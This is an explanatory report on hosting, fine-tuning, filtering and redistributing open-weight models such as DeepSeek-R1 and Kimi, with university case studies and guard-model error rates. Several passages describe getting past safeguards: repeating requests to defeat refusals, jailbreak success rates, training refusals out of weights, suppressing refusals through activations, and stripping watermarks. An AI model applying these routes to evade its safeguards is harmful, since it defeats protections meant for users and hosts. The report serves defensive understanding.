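# Safer redistributed versions of open-weight AI models: how institutions host, change and filter them for research

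## Open-weight models and the versions institutions make of them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. Universities, research institutes and companies run these models on their own or rented computers, often after changing them to produce less harmful output. Some keep the resulting model in-house, while others share it as a new download or as an online service that answers questions. In this report, the *original* is the model as its first developer released it, the *adapting institution* is the body that changes it, and a *redistributed version* is what that institution offers to other people.

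In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, described the benefits and risks of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An institution can host an open-weight model privately, without sending data to the developer, and adapt it to a task. It can also rely on the model staying the same, since no provider can alter or retire it. Some safety research requires the weights themselves. But AISI noted that nobody can recall weights once they are released, and that users can remove the safeguards. The original model therefore remains available even when an institution redistributes a safer version.

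### Weights, checkpoints and base models

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a long series of steps, and ends with a probability for each possible next piece of text. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. They start out random, and training gradually adjusts them to improve the predictions. What the model knows and how it behaves are spread through the same billions of weights, so it is hard to remove one piece of knowledge cleanly. Anyone who has the file of weights can also retrain any of it.

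"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers often call a release open when they have shared the weights but withheld the training data or the full code. An outsider can then modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment of training. Developers save many checkpoints and publish a few, and the differences between them can be large. One example is the family of models behind DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how these models all grew from one *base model*, DeepSeek-V3-Base. A base model has only learned to continue text, in this case from 14.8 trillion word-pieces, mostly Chinese and English. When asked a question, it may answer,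 or it may continue with more questions, as a web page might. Further training on example conversations turns it into an *instructed* model that does what the user asks. On IF-Eval, a test of whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, the base model scored 58.6 and the instructed model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 86.1.

DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model but used a different method. It first tried reinforcement learning alone, rewarding the model for correct answers in a set format. The resulting checkpoint, R1-Zero, reasoned well but wrote badly, mixed languages and scored 46.6 on IF-Eval. To make R1, the company added several thousand conversational examples, a round of reinforcement learning, a round of training on worked answers, and a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies. The harmlessness reward came from a separate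 model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and DeepSeek used it only in the final 400 of the last round's 1,700 steps. A short stretch of training near the end can shape much of how a model treats its users, and another institution can continue training from there.

Perplexity, Microsoft, and Huawei with Zhejiang University have all published changed versions of DeepSeek's R1, a 671-billion-parameter model whose MIT licence allows people to alter it and pass it on. R1 is a useful running example because these institutions had different ideas of what needed changing. The name can be confusing because DeepSeek also published several much smaller models that it had trained to imitate R1, and a result for one of those may not hold for the full model.

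### Fine-tuning, adapters and quantisation

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. An institution that wants more refusals collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal or safe answer, and trains the model until it reproduces the pattern. Training on harmful requests paired with compliant answers removes refusals. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard evaluations often missed the damage.

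Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of computing power. Training a low-rank adapter takes much less, because the engineer freezes each large table of weights *W* and trains only two thin tables, *B* and *A*. The model then computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width, or rank, of 16, *B* and *A* together hold 131,072, less than one per cent as many. The adapter fits in a small separate file that is easy to share, but a user who receives a safety adapter this way can leave it off.

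Quantisation means storing each weight in fewer bits. A common format uses 16 bits per weight. A 4-bit version rounds each weight to one of 16 levels and keeps a scaling factor for each small group of weights, so that software can recover approximate values. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, one of the largest open-weight models, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Rounding changes every weight slightly and may change the model's behaviour, so an institution that measured safety on the 16-bit model should measure it again on the compressed version it offers.

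### Two forms of redistribution

An institution that adapts a model can publish the new weights for download, or it can keep them on its own machines and run a *hosted endpoint*, a service that takes in prompts and returns answers. This choice determines which parts of the system the institution controls and which parts its users control.

| | Downloadable weights | Hosted endpoint |
|---|---|---|
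| Who runs the model | Whoever downloads it | The adapting institution |
| Who can see the prompts | The user | The institution, and possibly its cloud provider |
| Who decides on filters | The user, who can leave them out | The institution |
| Who can inspect or retrain the weights | The user | The institution |
| Can the institution withdraw it? | No, once copies exist | Yes, for everyone or for one user |

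Some developers offer a model first as a hosted service and then as downloadable weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is an earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company first offered it as a service in October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Until that date, Moonshot could have barred a user, tightened a filter or taken the model down. It can still do so on its own service, but not on copies held by others.

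Using an endpoint instead of the model's weights limits some kinds of research more than others. A social scientist who wants to ask a model ten thousand survey questions loses little by using an endpoint, but someone who studies how refusals arise inside the network cannot use one unless the institution adds special access.

### Where a safety change can go

An institution can intervene at four places, two of which are access to the model and the filters around it. It can limit access by requiring, for example, a university login or an application that states the purpose. It can also add filters that check prompts, answers or both. DeepSeek does this on its own R1 service. Software compares each user's query with a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange and a written set of safety rules to DeepSeek-V3, whose verdict determines whether the service retracts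 the answer. People who download R1 do not get this filtering, and Guo and colleagues advise developers who offer R1 to the public to build something similar.

The remaining two places are inside the weights. Safety fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour, so that it declines requests it could fulfil. Other methods limit what the model knows. Data filtering removes hazardous material before training, while unlearning tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model. An institution adapting an existing model can rarely use data filtering, because it would have to repeat the original training at enormous expense, usually without the original data.

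When people download a model, the only safeguards they receive are changes to its weights. AISI makes the same distinction, noting that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access, while refusal training remains in the published model but is often easy to reverse. A hosted endpoint can combine all of these measures, so it protects its users better than a download does, whatever its drawbacks for researchers.

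### Which open-weight models lead in late 2026

R1 is nearly two years old and well behind the best current models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared releases on the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. He measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model, one that users can reach only through its developer's service, first matched its score. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight field with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The field's lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model is released. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, stood at 368 points. Amazon Ergo, published two days earlier, led the American open-weight models with 323 points and a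 lag of 177 days.

Other measurements give a similar or somewhat longer lag. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI put the average at four months for January to May 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. For hacking skills, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, and Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in October. AISI has since found, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that K3.1 Pro matches a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

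The kind of test matters more than these averages suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The results Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show a similar pattern. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On Amazon's own unpublished set of very long tasks, the best open-weight model, Ergo, scored 20.5 and Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. Amazon ran most of these tests itself, but it had little reason to favour a competitor's closed model. An institution that chooses an open-weight model for research can therefore get close to the best available performance on ordinary work, but should expect much less on projects that run for many hours.

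### Three kinds of harm

A model can accidentally harm people who weren't seeking anything harmful. For example, it might suggest a dangerous dose to a student who asks about combining two medicines, or reply to someone in distress in a way that makes things worse. Because these users aren't trying to get around safeguards, the harm depends almost entirely on the model's default behaviour, which an institution can improve for everyone who uses its adapted version.

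A casual misuser types a harmful request, may reword it or paste in a *jailbreak* (a prompt written to get past a model's refusals) from a forum, and gives up if that fails. Modest obstacles can stop such a person, but they have to work on repeated attempts too. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a 2026 open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

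A misuser willing to put in time, money and skill can train the refusals out of downloaded weights, or ignore the safer version and download the original. Refusals added to a university's version don't affect copies elsewhere. Misuse need not cost much. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

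### How to read the safety scores

The simplest measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful answer under a given method of attack. It can be interpreted only if the method and the number of tries are known. If each try has a 10% chance of success and tries are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

DeepSeek tested R1 with and without its filter. Guo and colleagues wrote 1,120 questions on risky subjects, half in Chinese and half in English, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the answers into safe, unsafe and rejected. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the plain questions and 85.9% of the questions with jailbreaks attached, which were drawn from a stock of 2,232. With the filter, those rates fell to 8.5% and 4.3%, but the share of rejected questions rose from 5.6% to 27.3% on the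 plain set and reached 87.3% with jailbreaks. The closed models in the same comparison, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 10.7% and 26.2% unsafe, ran with whatever filters their makers use, so it is fairer to compare them with the filtered R1.

A yes-or-no count treats a vague, useless answer as a full success for the attacker. StrongREJECT corrects for this. A grader, itself a language model, notes whether the model refused and rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score for one answer is

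score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. The model's score is the average over all requests, and lower is safer.

A model that refused every prompt would get a perfect StrongREJECT score of 0 but be useless. XSTest detects this problem with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that only look alarming, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, a routine computing task. Refusing a safe prompt is called *over-refusal*. The rates of over-refusal and of answering unsafe prompts should be reported separately, because a combined figure hides which mistake a model makes. For example, a model that refused all 450 prompts would still get 44% of them right.

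Scores also depend on what the test's designers count as harm and how much of the output the grader reads. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, R1 without its filter scored 35 out of 100 for safety. Guo and colleagues attributed much of the low score to copyright, since R1 would write out song lyrics on request. When they graded only the final answer, and not the reasoning before it, the score rose to 58.

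## Running a model on university or cloud hardware

Downloading a large open-weight model takes a few hours, but turning it into a service for a thousand people takes longer. The institution needs GPUs (the graphics processors that do a model's arithmetic) with enough memory, software to share them among users, and rules about who may log in and what the service records. These rules also affect safety, because a host can only act on misuse that it can notice and trace to someone.

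### Choosing and checking the files

Hosting a model starts with choosing a checkpoint. A chat service needs an instruction-tuned model rather than a base model. Model names can mislead. For example, *Providing On-Prem GenAI Inference Services to a Campus Community* (Rodenbeck, Gough and colleagues, 2025) lists "DeepSeek-r1:1.5B" among the models that Purdue University in Indiana offers. This is a small model trained to imitate R1, with less than a four-hundredth of its parameters.

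The institution also has to choose a numerical precision, which often means downloading the files from someone other than the developer. SGLang's *DeepSeek V3/V3.1/R1 Usage*, a manual for software that runs such models, links to compressed copies of R1 from Meituan, AMD, NVIDIA and others. Each copy needs its own safety tests.

Next, the institution verifies the files it downloaded. A publisher can list a hash for each file, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If the institution computes the same hash from its own copy, the copy is complete and unaltered since the publisher made the list. A matching hash doesn't show that the model behaves well. The file format also affects security, because some older formats can run code when a program opens them, while safetensors files hold only numbers and labels.

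Some models need extra code. *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, switches on a setting called "trust remote code" because Kimi K2.5 uses components that the standard software lacks. The setting runs code supplied with the model on the centre's own machines. Someone should read that code first, and the institution should then use only the exact version they read.

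### Calculating the memory

The weights have to fit in the GPUs' combined memory, and their size is easy to work out:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

DeepSeek published R1 at 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, so its 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB. A server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory, which is 31 GB too little for the parameters alone. DeepSeek's instructions describe running the model across two such servers, which together have sixteen GPUs and 1,280 GB.

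R1 is a *mixture of experts*, a model made of many sub-networks ("experts"), only a few of which are used for each token (a word-piece that the model reads or writes). It uses about 37 billion parameters per token. This greatly reduces computation but doesn't save memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them must stay loaded.

Most of the memory left free by the weights goes to the *key-value cache*, which stores intermediate results for every token of every open conversation so that the model does not have to recompute them. The cache grows with the length of the conversations and the number of users. Eight H200 GPUs have 1,128 GB of memory in total (141 GB each), and R1's weights leave 457 GB of it free. The number of tokens that fit in this space depends on the settings. In the simplest arrangement, according to SGLang, every GPU keeps a copy of the same cache.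 vLLM's *DeepSeek V3*, a recipe that also applies to R1, describes an arrangement for eight AMD GPUs in which each GPU caches different conversations, and puts the total capacity at roughly eight times as much.

Newer models are larger, but their developers often publish them at 4 bits. Kimi K2.6, a 2026 model from Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters, about 50% more than R1. It still runs on eight H200s, and vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* lists a requirement of about 640 GB in total. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that it barely fits on one server with eight B300 GPUs and needs at least sixteen of the slightly older B200s. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the same size, so a university that wants to host it needs similar hardware.

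| Model and precision | Weights by the formula | GPUs that can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, 4-bit | 35 GB | 1 with at least 40 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1, 4-bit | 336 GB | 8 H100, or 4 B200 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8-bit | 671 GB | 8 H200, or 16 H100 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 16-bit | 1,342 GB | 16 H200, or 32 H100 |
| Kimi K2.6, 4-bit | 500 GB | 8 H200 |
| Kimi K3, 4-bit | 1,400 GB | 8 B300 (barely), or 16 B200 |

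The 4-bit figures are a little low because the files also contain scaling factors and may keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Lambda, a cloud company, puts the Kimi K3 files at about 1,560 GB.

### Serving engine, gateway and logs

A *serving engine* is the program that loads the weights, splits them across the GPUs and processes many users' requests together. Purdue's staff compared two engines, vLLM and Ollama. vLLM produced four to five times as many tokens in the same time, but they chose Ollama because it can swap models in and out of a single GPU and their users wanted a choice of models. On a shared supercomputer, the engine may have to run as an ordinary job with a time limit. The example job in Discoverer's guide stops after 24 hours, which suits an experiment but not a campus service.

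The engine may not check who is sending requests. In vLLM's example for Kimi K2.6, the user's program connects with the word "EMPTY" where a password-like key would go. An institution therefore puts a *gateway* in front of the engine, which checks each user's login, enforces quotas and passes the request on. Purdue uses Open WebUI, a free chat interface, connected to CILogon, which lets researchers sign in with their home university's account. A gateway is also a good place to run a guard model, a separate classifier that blocks harmful prompts or answers.

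Quotas matter more now that people run agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task. *Where LLMs Live*, a teaching page from ESIIL, an environmental data science centre at the University of Colorado, warns that one person's agent may make dozens or hundreds of calls. At NHR@FAU, a supercomputing centre at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany, one user consumed almost five billion tokens in four weeks, more than 15% of the total.

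The institution must decide what to log. Usage records that hold the account, time, model and number of tokens are enough to enforce quotas or spot a runaway program, but the institution needs the prompts and answers to find out whether someone asked for malware. NHR@FAU doesn't log these, and accepts that it has "no insight into how people use the service". Purdue staff found that, by default, Open WebUI's usage statistics left out both deleted chats and messages sent by programs, so even simple counting required changes to the database.

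The host must also decide how long to keep the logs. It might keep usage records for a year and conversations for 30 days, and let one named person read a conversation only after a complaint or an alert. Deleting conversations sooner limits what a break-in could expose. But if a complaint arrives 31 days after a conversation, the host can tell who was using the service but not what they asked.

### Three university services

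In autumn 2024, Purdue opened AnvilGPT for researchers across the United States who use its Anvil supercomputer, and GenAI Studio for its own campus. Each runs on two GPUs with 96 GB of memory and offers about 15 models, mostly at 4 bits. The hardware for both cost about $100,000, and researchers pay nothing. The services have more than 1,000 users, about 40% of whom are active each month, so the hardware cost roughly $250 per active user, excluding staff and electricity. Models with 70 billion parameters account for 35–40% of use, even though Purdue made smaller ones the default. The full R1 would not fit on either service, even at 4 bits.

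Rodenbeck and colleagues compare their costs with the multimillion-dollar contracts that other university systems have signed with AI companies. The comparison somewhat favors Purdue, since those contracts cover whole university systems and the $100,000 excludes the cost of the staff who built and maintain the service. Their argument for building a service is strongest for universities that already employ such staff and own some of the machines.

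NHR@FAU limited its free service after it became popular. The centre started the service without any funding in late October 2025, and within about eight months it had issued more than 200 API keys, the secret strings that programs send to identify themselves. About 70% went to members of its own university. On a good day the service handled a million requests and two billion tokens. It ran on six data-centre GPUs lent by groups in Hof and Würzburg, one small GPU belonging to the university, and others that the director's budget paid for temporarily. Some requests took up to 45 minutes. The limits began on 22 June 2026, and the centre also removed many of the largest models, including Kimi K2.6.

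The centre owns many more GPUs, but it bought most of them with grants that don't allow it to dedicate machines permanently to a service like this. It decided against charging users because each key would need a budget holder's approval, students would lose access, and someone would have to run the billing.

The value of what the service provided is hard to estimate. At the prices NHR@FAU quotes for OpenAI's high-end models, $5 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, two billion tokens would cost between $10,000 and $30,000. At the prices it quotes for gpt-oss-120b, one of the open-weight models it hosts, they would cost between $200 and $800. The lower range is closer to the value of what users received, although some of the hosted models were larger and more expensive to run. The user who used five billion tokens eventually went back to commercial agents because they worked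 better.

The CUNY AI Lab, at the City University of New York, owns no GPUs for its service. It pays to use open-weight models through Amazon Bedrock, Cloudflare's AI Gateway and OpenRouter, and builds its own applications on top of them. The university has about 225,000 degree students on 25 campuses and the lab has a fixed budget, so the price per token matters greatly. In a July 2026 comparison by the lab, open-weight models cost $0.87 to $4.40 per million output tokens, while leading closed models cost $12 to $30. The lab can also change provider without changing the model. One of its applications still ran on Anthropic's Claude at that time, but the lab planned to move it to an open-weight model.

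### Inspecting a hosted model from a distance

All three services return text, which is of little use to someone studying what happens inside a network. Researchers in that field have often settled for weak models they can run themselves. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 papers on model internals. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%.

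The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared American facility built to fix this. Northeastern University developed it with the national supercomputing centre in Illinois, as NDIF's *The Fabric* explains, and the US National Science Foundation funds it. Researchers write experiments in Python using the NNsight package, which records which internal values to read, which to overwrite and what to calculate from them, then sends this plan to NDIF. The facility already has the model in memory. It runs the prompt, carries out the plan at the points it specifies and returns only the results the researcher asked to save.

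In one demonstration, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three of its neurons to a high value. This reverses the meaning of the model's continuation, producing, for example, "lie" instead of "truth". An ordinary endpoint can't support this experiment, because engines such as vLLM let users see only the model's inputs and outputs.

NDIF also saves time, because a researcher with a private allocation on a supercomputer has to load the model first, and larger models take longer to load. In tests on models of up to 66 billion parameters, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that NDIF was faster for those with about three billion or more. Several people can share one copy of a model on NDIF, because each experiment leaves the stored weights unchanged. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon gives each researcher a separate copy, because it lets them run any code.

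Users of NDIF can't directly access the stored weights, and they can only use a model if its developer has granted them access on Hugging Face, the main download site. These barriers are modest, because NDIF's *NNsight* offers free keys on registration and lists Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models as open for public use. Someone who can overwrite a model's internal activity may be able to suppress its refusals, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that their tools could help people exploit a model's weaknesses. Still, NDIF can cancel a key, which makes it a useful middle option between an endpoint that returns only text and a full download.

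### Own machines, national facilities and commercial clouds

National facilities also run ordinary services. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago launched one in May 2026. *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science* (Collins, 2026) describes it as cloud-like access to models on the laboratory's supercomputers. *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne* (Woodie, 2026) reports that it offers dozens of open models to scientists from the Department of Energy's laboratories and its Genesis Mission. Researchers elsewhere may therefore not qualify.

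| | Own machines | National research facility | Commercial cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Hardware at the start, then staff, power and repairs | Often free to eligible researchers | By the GPU-hour or by the token |
| Where prompts go | They can stay on campus | To the facility, under its rules | To one or more companies, under contract |
| Who chooses the model and filters | The institution | The facility | The institution if it rents GPUs; partly the provider if it buys tokens |
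| Typical trouble | Idle or overloaded GPUs | Eligibility rules and waiting | Rising bills and dependence on the provider |

Whether owning or renting GPUs saves money depends mainly on how busy they are. The cost per token is the hourly cost of the machines divided by the number of tokens they produce per hour. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a test on 96 H100 GPUs in a commercial cloud that cost $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged. That figure assumes a constant stream of work. If the machines were busy only a fifth of the time, the cost would rise to about $1, eliminating the saving, and at 5% it would be $4. Campus use rises and falls with lectures, deadlines and holidays, and a university with eight GPUs can't use every efficiency available to a cluster of 96.

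ESIIL similarly concludes that owning hardware saves money when demand is high and predictable, while buying tokens is usually cheaper when demand is low or irregular. For many universities, then, control is a better reason to own machines than saving money. They can keep an old model running so that others can repeat a study, or give it to a researcher who wants to retrain it.

### What a host can do about misuse

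Whichever hardware it uses, an institution that hosts a model can identify its users, log what they do, cut off their access and replace the model. These powers work best against casual misuse. A student who has signed in with a university account knows that the university can trace a request, and this may deter misuse. But a login is no evidence of good intentions, and many people can share one access key. One NHR@FAU user uses the service to add capacity to a group's own chatbots, so the centre may see only one key for dozens of people.

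Revoking access takes effect at once, but only on that service, so it mostly protects the university's machines and reputation. A person who loses a university account can still download the original model, or pay a commercial provider to run one that is too large for their own hardware. The CUNY AI Lab's price list shows Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, on sale for $3.49 per million output tokens. A commercial provider may have its own rules and records, but it won't necessarily know that a university has banned the buyer.

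Replacing the model is a host's most useful power against accidental harm. If a model turns out to give dangerous medical advice, the host can switch everyone to a corrected version overnight. But replacing a model can also disrupt research. One NHR@FAU user was screening publications with MiniMax-M3, had found it better than gpt-oss-120b for this, and described being "heavily dependent" on the service. The centre removed MiniMax-M3 and other models in June. A host can reduce the disruption by announcing changes in advance, recording exactly which version produced each answer, and keeping old versions available to people in the middle of a study.

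Once an institution hands over the weights, it loses all four powers over that copy. If it controlled access to the download, it may know who downloaded the file, but not who uses it now or for what. It can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. If the recipient runs a gateway with logins and logs, the recipient holds these powers instead.

### Privacy and misuse prevention

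Universities and their users often describe local hosting as safe or secure, usually meaning that it protects data, which is a real benefit. One research group uses NHR@FAU's service to find and flag patients' details in clinical records, and considers this safer than human review, partly because fewer people have to read the records. Another group points out that its data never leaves Bavaria, and uses the service for internal notes that it would never send to a commercial provider. Purdue's users also raised concerns about data protection in commercial services before the university built its own.

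Hosting a model privately keeps users' data away from outside companies, but it doesn't make the model less likely to help with something harmful. The same weights, run with the same settings, behave the same way on a campus server as in a commercial data centre. Rodenbeck and colleagues describe their changes to Open WebUI, including a new database, better PDF reading, image generation and usage statistics, but none of these changes is meant to reduce harmful output.

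The two aims can also conflict. If a host stores no conversations, an intruder has none to steal, but the host also has none to examine after a complaint. A host can ease this conflict by automatically checking each prompt as it arrives and storing only those that are flagged, though this works only as well as the check.

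## Filtering prompts and answers

Filtering prompts saves the computation needed to produce answers that nobody should receive, while filtering answers can catch harmful text even when the prompt looked harmless. Neither filter changes the model's weights, so a host can add, adjust or remove one in minutes.

### Stanford's Alpaca demo

In March 2023 a group at Stanford University put a filter in front of a model it had adapted, and closed the service within days. *Alpaca*, by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, describes how the group started with LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta had released under a non-commercial licence. The group spent less than $500 having OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 examples in the style of 175 instructions and answers written by people. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. In a blind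 comparison, five of the authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

The Stanford group opened a public demo of its model so that other people could look for failures, and gave the demo two safeguards. The first was a filter that used OpenAI's moderation service to block content that was harmful as defined by OpenAI's usage policies.

The second was a watermark, a statistical pattern in the wording that lets other people detect, with some probability, that a text came from Alpaca. The group used a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had published that year. Before the model picks each token, software uses the preceding text to sort the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but anyone who knows the sorting rule can rebuild the lists and count. If half the vocabulary is green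 each time, an ordinary text of *T* tokens should contain about *T*/2 green ones. For a text with *G* green tokens, the detector computes

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4).

With 140 green tokens out of 200, z is about 5.7, and a score at least that high would occur by chance in about one in a hundred million texts. With 14 out of 20, the proportion is the same but z is only 1.8, and chance produces a score at least that high about 6% of the time. A watermark is therefore weak evidence in short texts, and rewording a long text gradually removes the watermark. It also doesn't block any output, but it can help trace spam or disinformation after someone has spread it.

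The Alpaca demo closed on 21 March, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). The group said that the demo had mostly achieved its goal of sharing the research, and that it was closing the demo because of hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs* also gave false statements as a reason, though the group's own explanation didn't mention them. Alpaca did make false statements, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it hasn't been for decades. A moderation filter would have missed this error, because it looks for categories such as hate or violence and doesn't check facts.

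The 52,000 examples, the code that generated them and the training code all stayed public. The group later released a file of weight differences, tatsu-lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B*, which anyone with Meta's LLaMA weights can use to rebuild Alpaca exactly. A rebuilt copy has no content filter. It also has no watermark, because the watermarking software was separate from the weights and acted on the model's choice of tokens. Taori and colleagues wrote at the launch that people could get around both safeguards once the weights were released, or by training a similar model themselves, and said they hoped to set an example of good practice.

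### How a guard model reaches a decision

Today a host would more likely run its own guard model than depend on an outside service. The guard model takes the prompt, sometimes with the answer or the earlier conversation, applies a policy and produces a score. The host's software then compares the score with a threshold. If a prompt scores 0.62 for fraud, the software blocks it at a threshold of 0.5 but allows it at 0.7.

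Some guard models have a policy that is fixed during training. One is Iris Content Guard, which the AI company Reflection released in November 2026. It reads a conversation once and returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, for categories such as biological weapons, fraud, privacy and self-harm (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, *Iris Content Guard*, 2026). By default, it flags anything that scores 0.5 or more in any category. It learned these categories from about 167,000 examples that other language models had labelled or scored. A host can set a different threshold for each category, but can't redefine "cyber offence" to suit a computer security course without retraining the model. Reflection built Iris to sort through logged conversations, and it runs on a single 80 GB GPU.

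OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard lets the host write the policy. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), older classifiers aren't given a policy and have to infer one from thousands of labelled examples. The new model receives the host's written rules along with each text to judge, and it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The tests for *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guard models of this type, supplied the rules and the conversation through separate channels, which helps prevent the model from treating a user's text as part of the rules.

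A university might write: "Flag requests for working malware. Do not flag requests to explain how a published malware sample works, or to write rules that detect it." If the security department complains that the filter still blocks its coursework, someone can add a sentence to the policy the same day. Staff can also read the model's written reasoning to see which rule it gave as the reason for flagging a prompt.

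OpenAI acknowledges that, despite this flexibility, gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that it takes too much time and computation to check everything easily. In Ovalle and colleagues' tests, the smaller of its two versions wrote about 1,750 tokens per item at its highest effort setting and used three times as much computation as Iris. OpenAI's own services run small, fast classifiers first and send only the relevant material to a slower reasoning model. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16% of total computation in some of OpenAI's launches.

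A written verdict is also harder to adjust than a score. A host can derive a score from the probability that the guard model assigns to "violates" rather than "safe", but if the model reasons before giving its verdict, that probability is usually close to 0 or 1. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 then changes few decisions.

### Measured error rates

Two tests from 2026 give very different impressions of how good guard models are. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom sells guard models, tested 24 systems on 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and deliberately left out borderline cases. Ovalle and colleagues used 1,479 harmful and 1,716 safe requests, many of them borderline. They work for the company that makes Iris, so Iris's lead over the other models deserves some caution. The shares of harmful requests caught in their test, marked "about" below, are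 calculated from the combined accuracy scores and false-alarm counts they published.

| Guard model | Clear-cut prompts: harmful caught | Clear-cut prompts: harmless flagged | With grey-area prompts: harmful caught | With grey-area prompts: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | about 65% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 94.9% | 0.0% | about 86% | 29.3% |
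| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 82.3% | – | about 50% | 5.9% |
| Iris Content Guard | – | – | about 91% | 11.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | – | – |
| OpenAI moderation service | 74.1% | 2.3% | – | – |

Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its strict mode counts controversial prompts as harmful and its loose mode lets them through. In strict mode it flagged none of the harmless prompts in the first test and 29.3% of them in the second. The filter was the same, and most of the difference must come from how close the harmless prompts were to the line. (The first test had only 300 harmless prompts, so the true rate there could be as high as 1.3%.)

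The second pair of columns matters more for universities, because their users include toxicologists, historians of terrorism and students learning to attack computer networks, whose ordinary questions are in the grey area. A vendor that quotes a false-alarm rate near zero has probably measured it on plainly harmless questions, such as those about cooking and travel.

People disagree about what counts as harmful, which also limits how precise any of these figures can be. Ovalle and colleagues found that the labels in their training data matched the majority view of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of answers.

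### Why most alarms can be false

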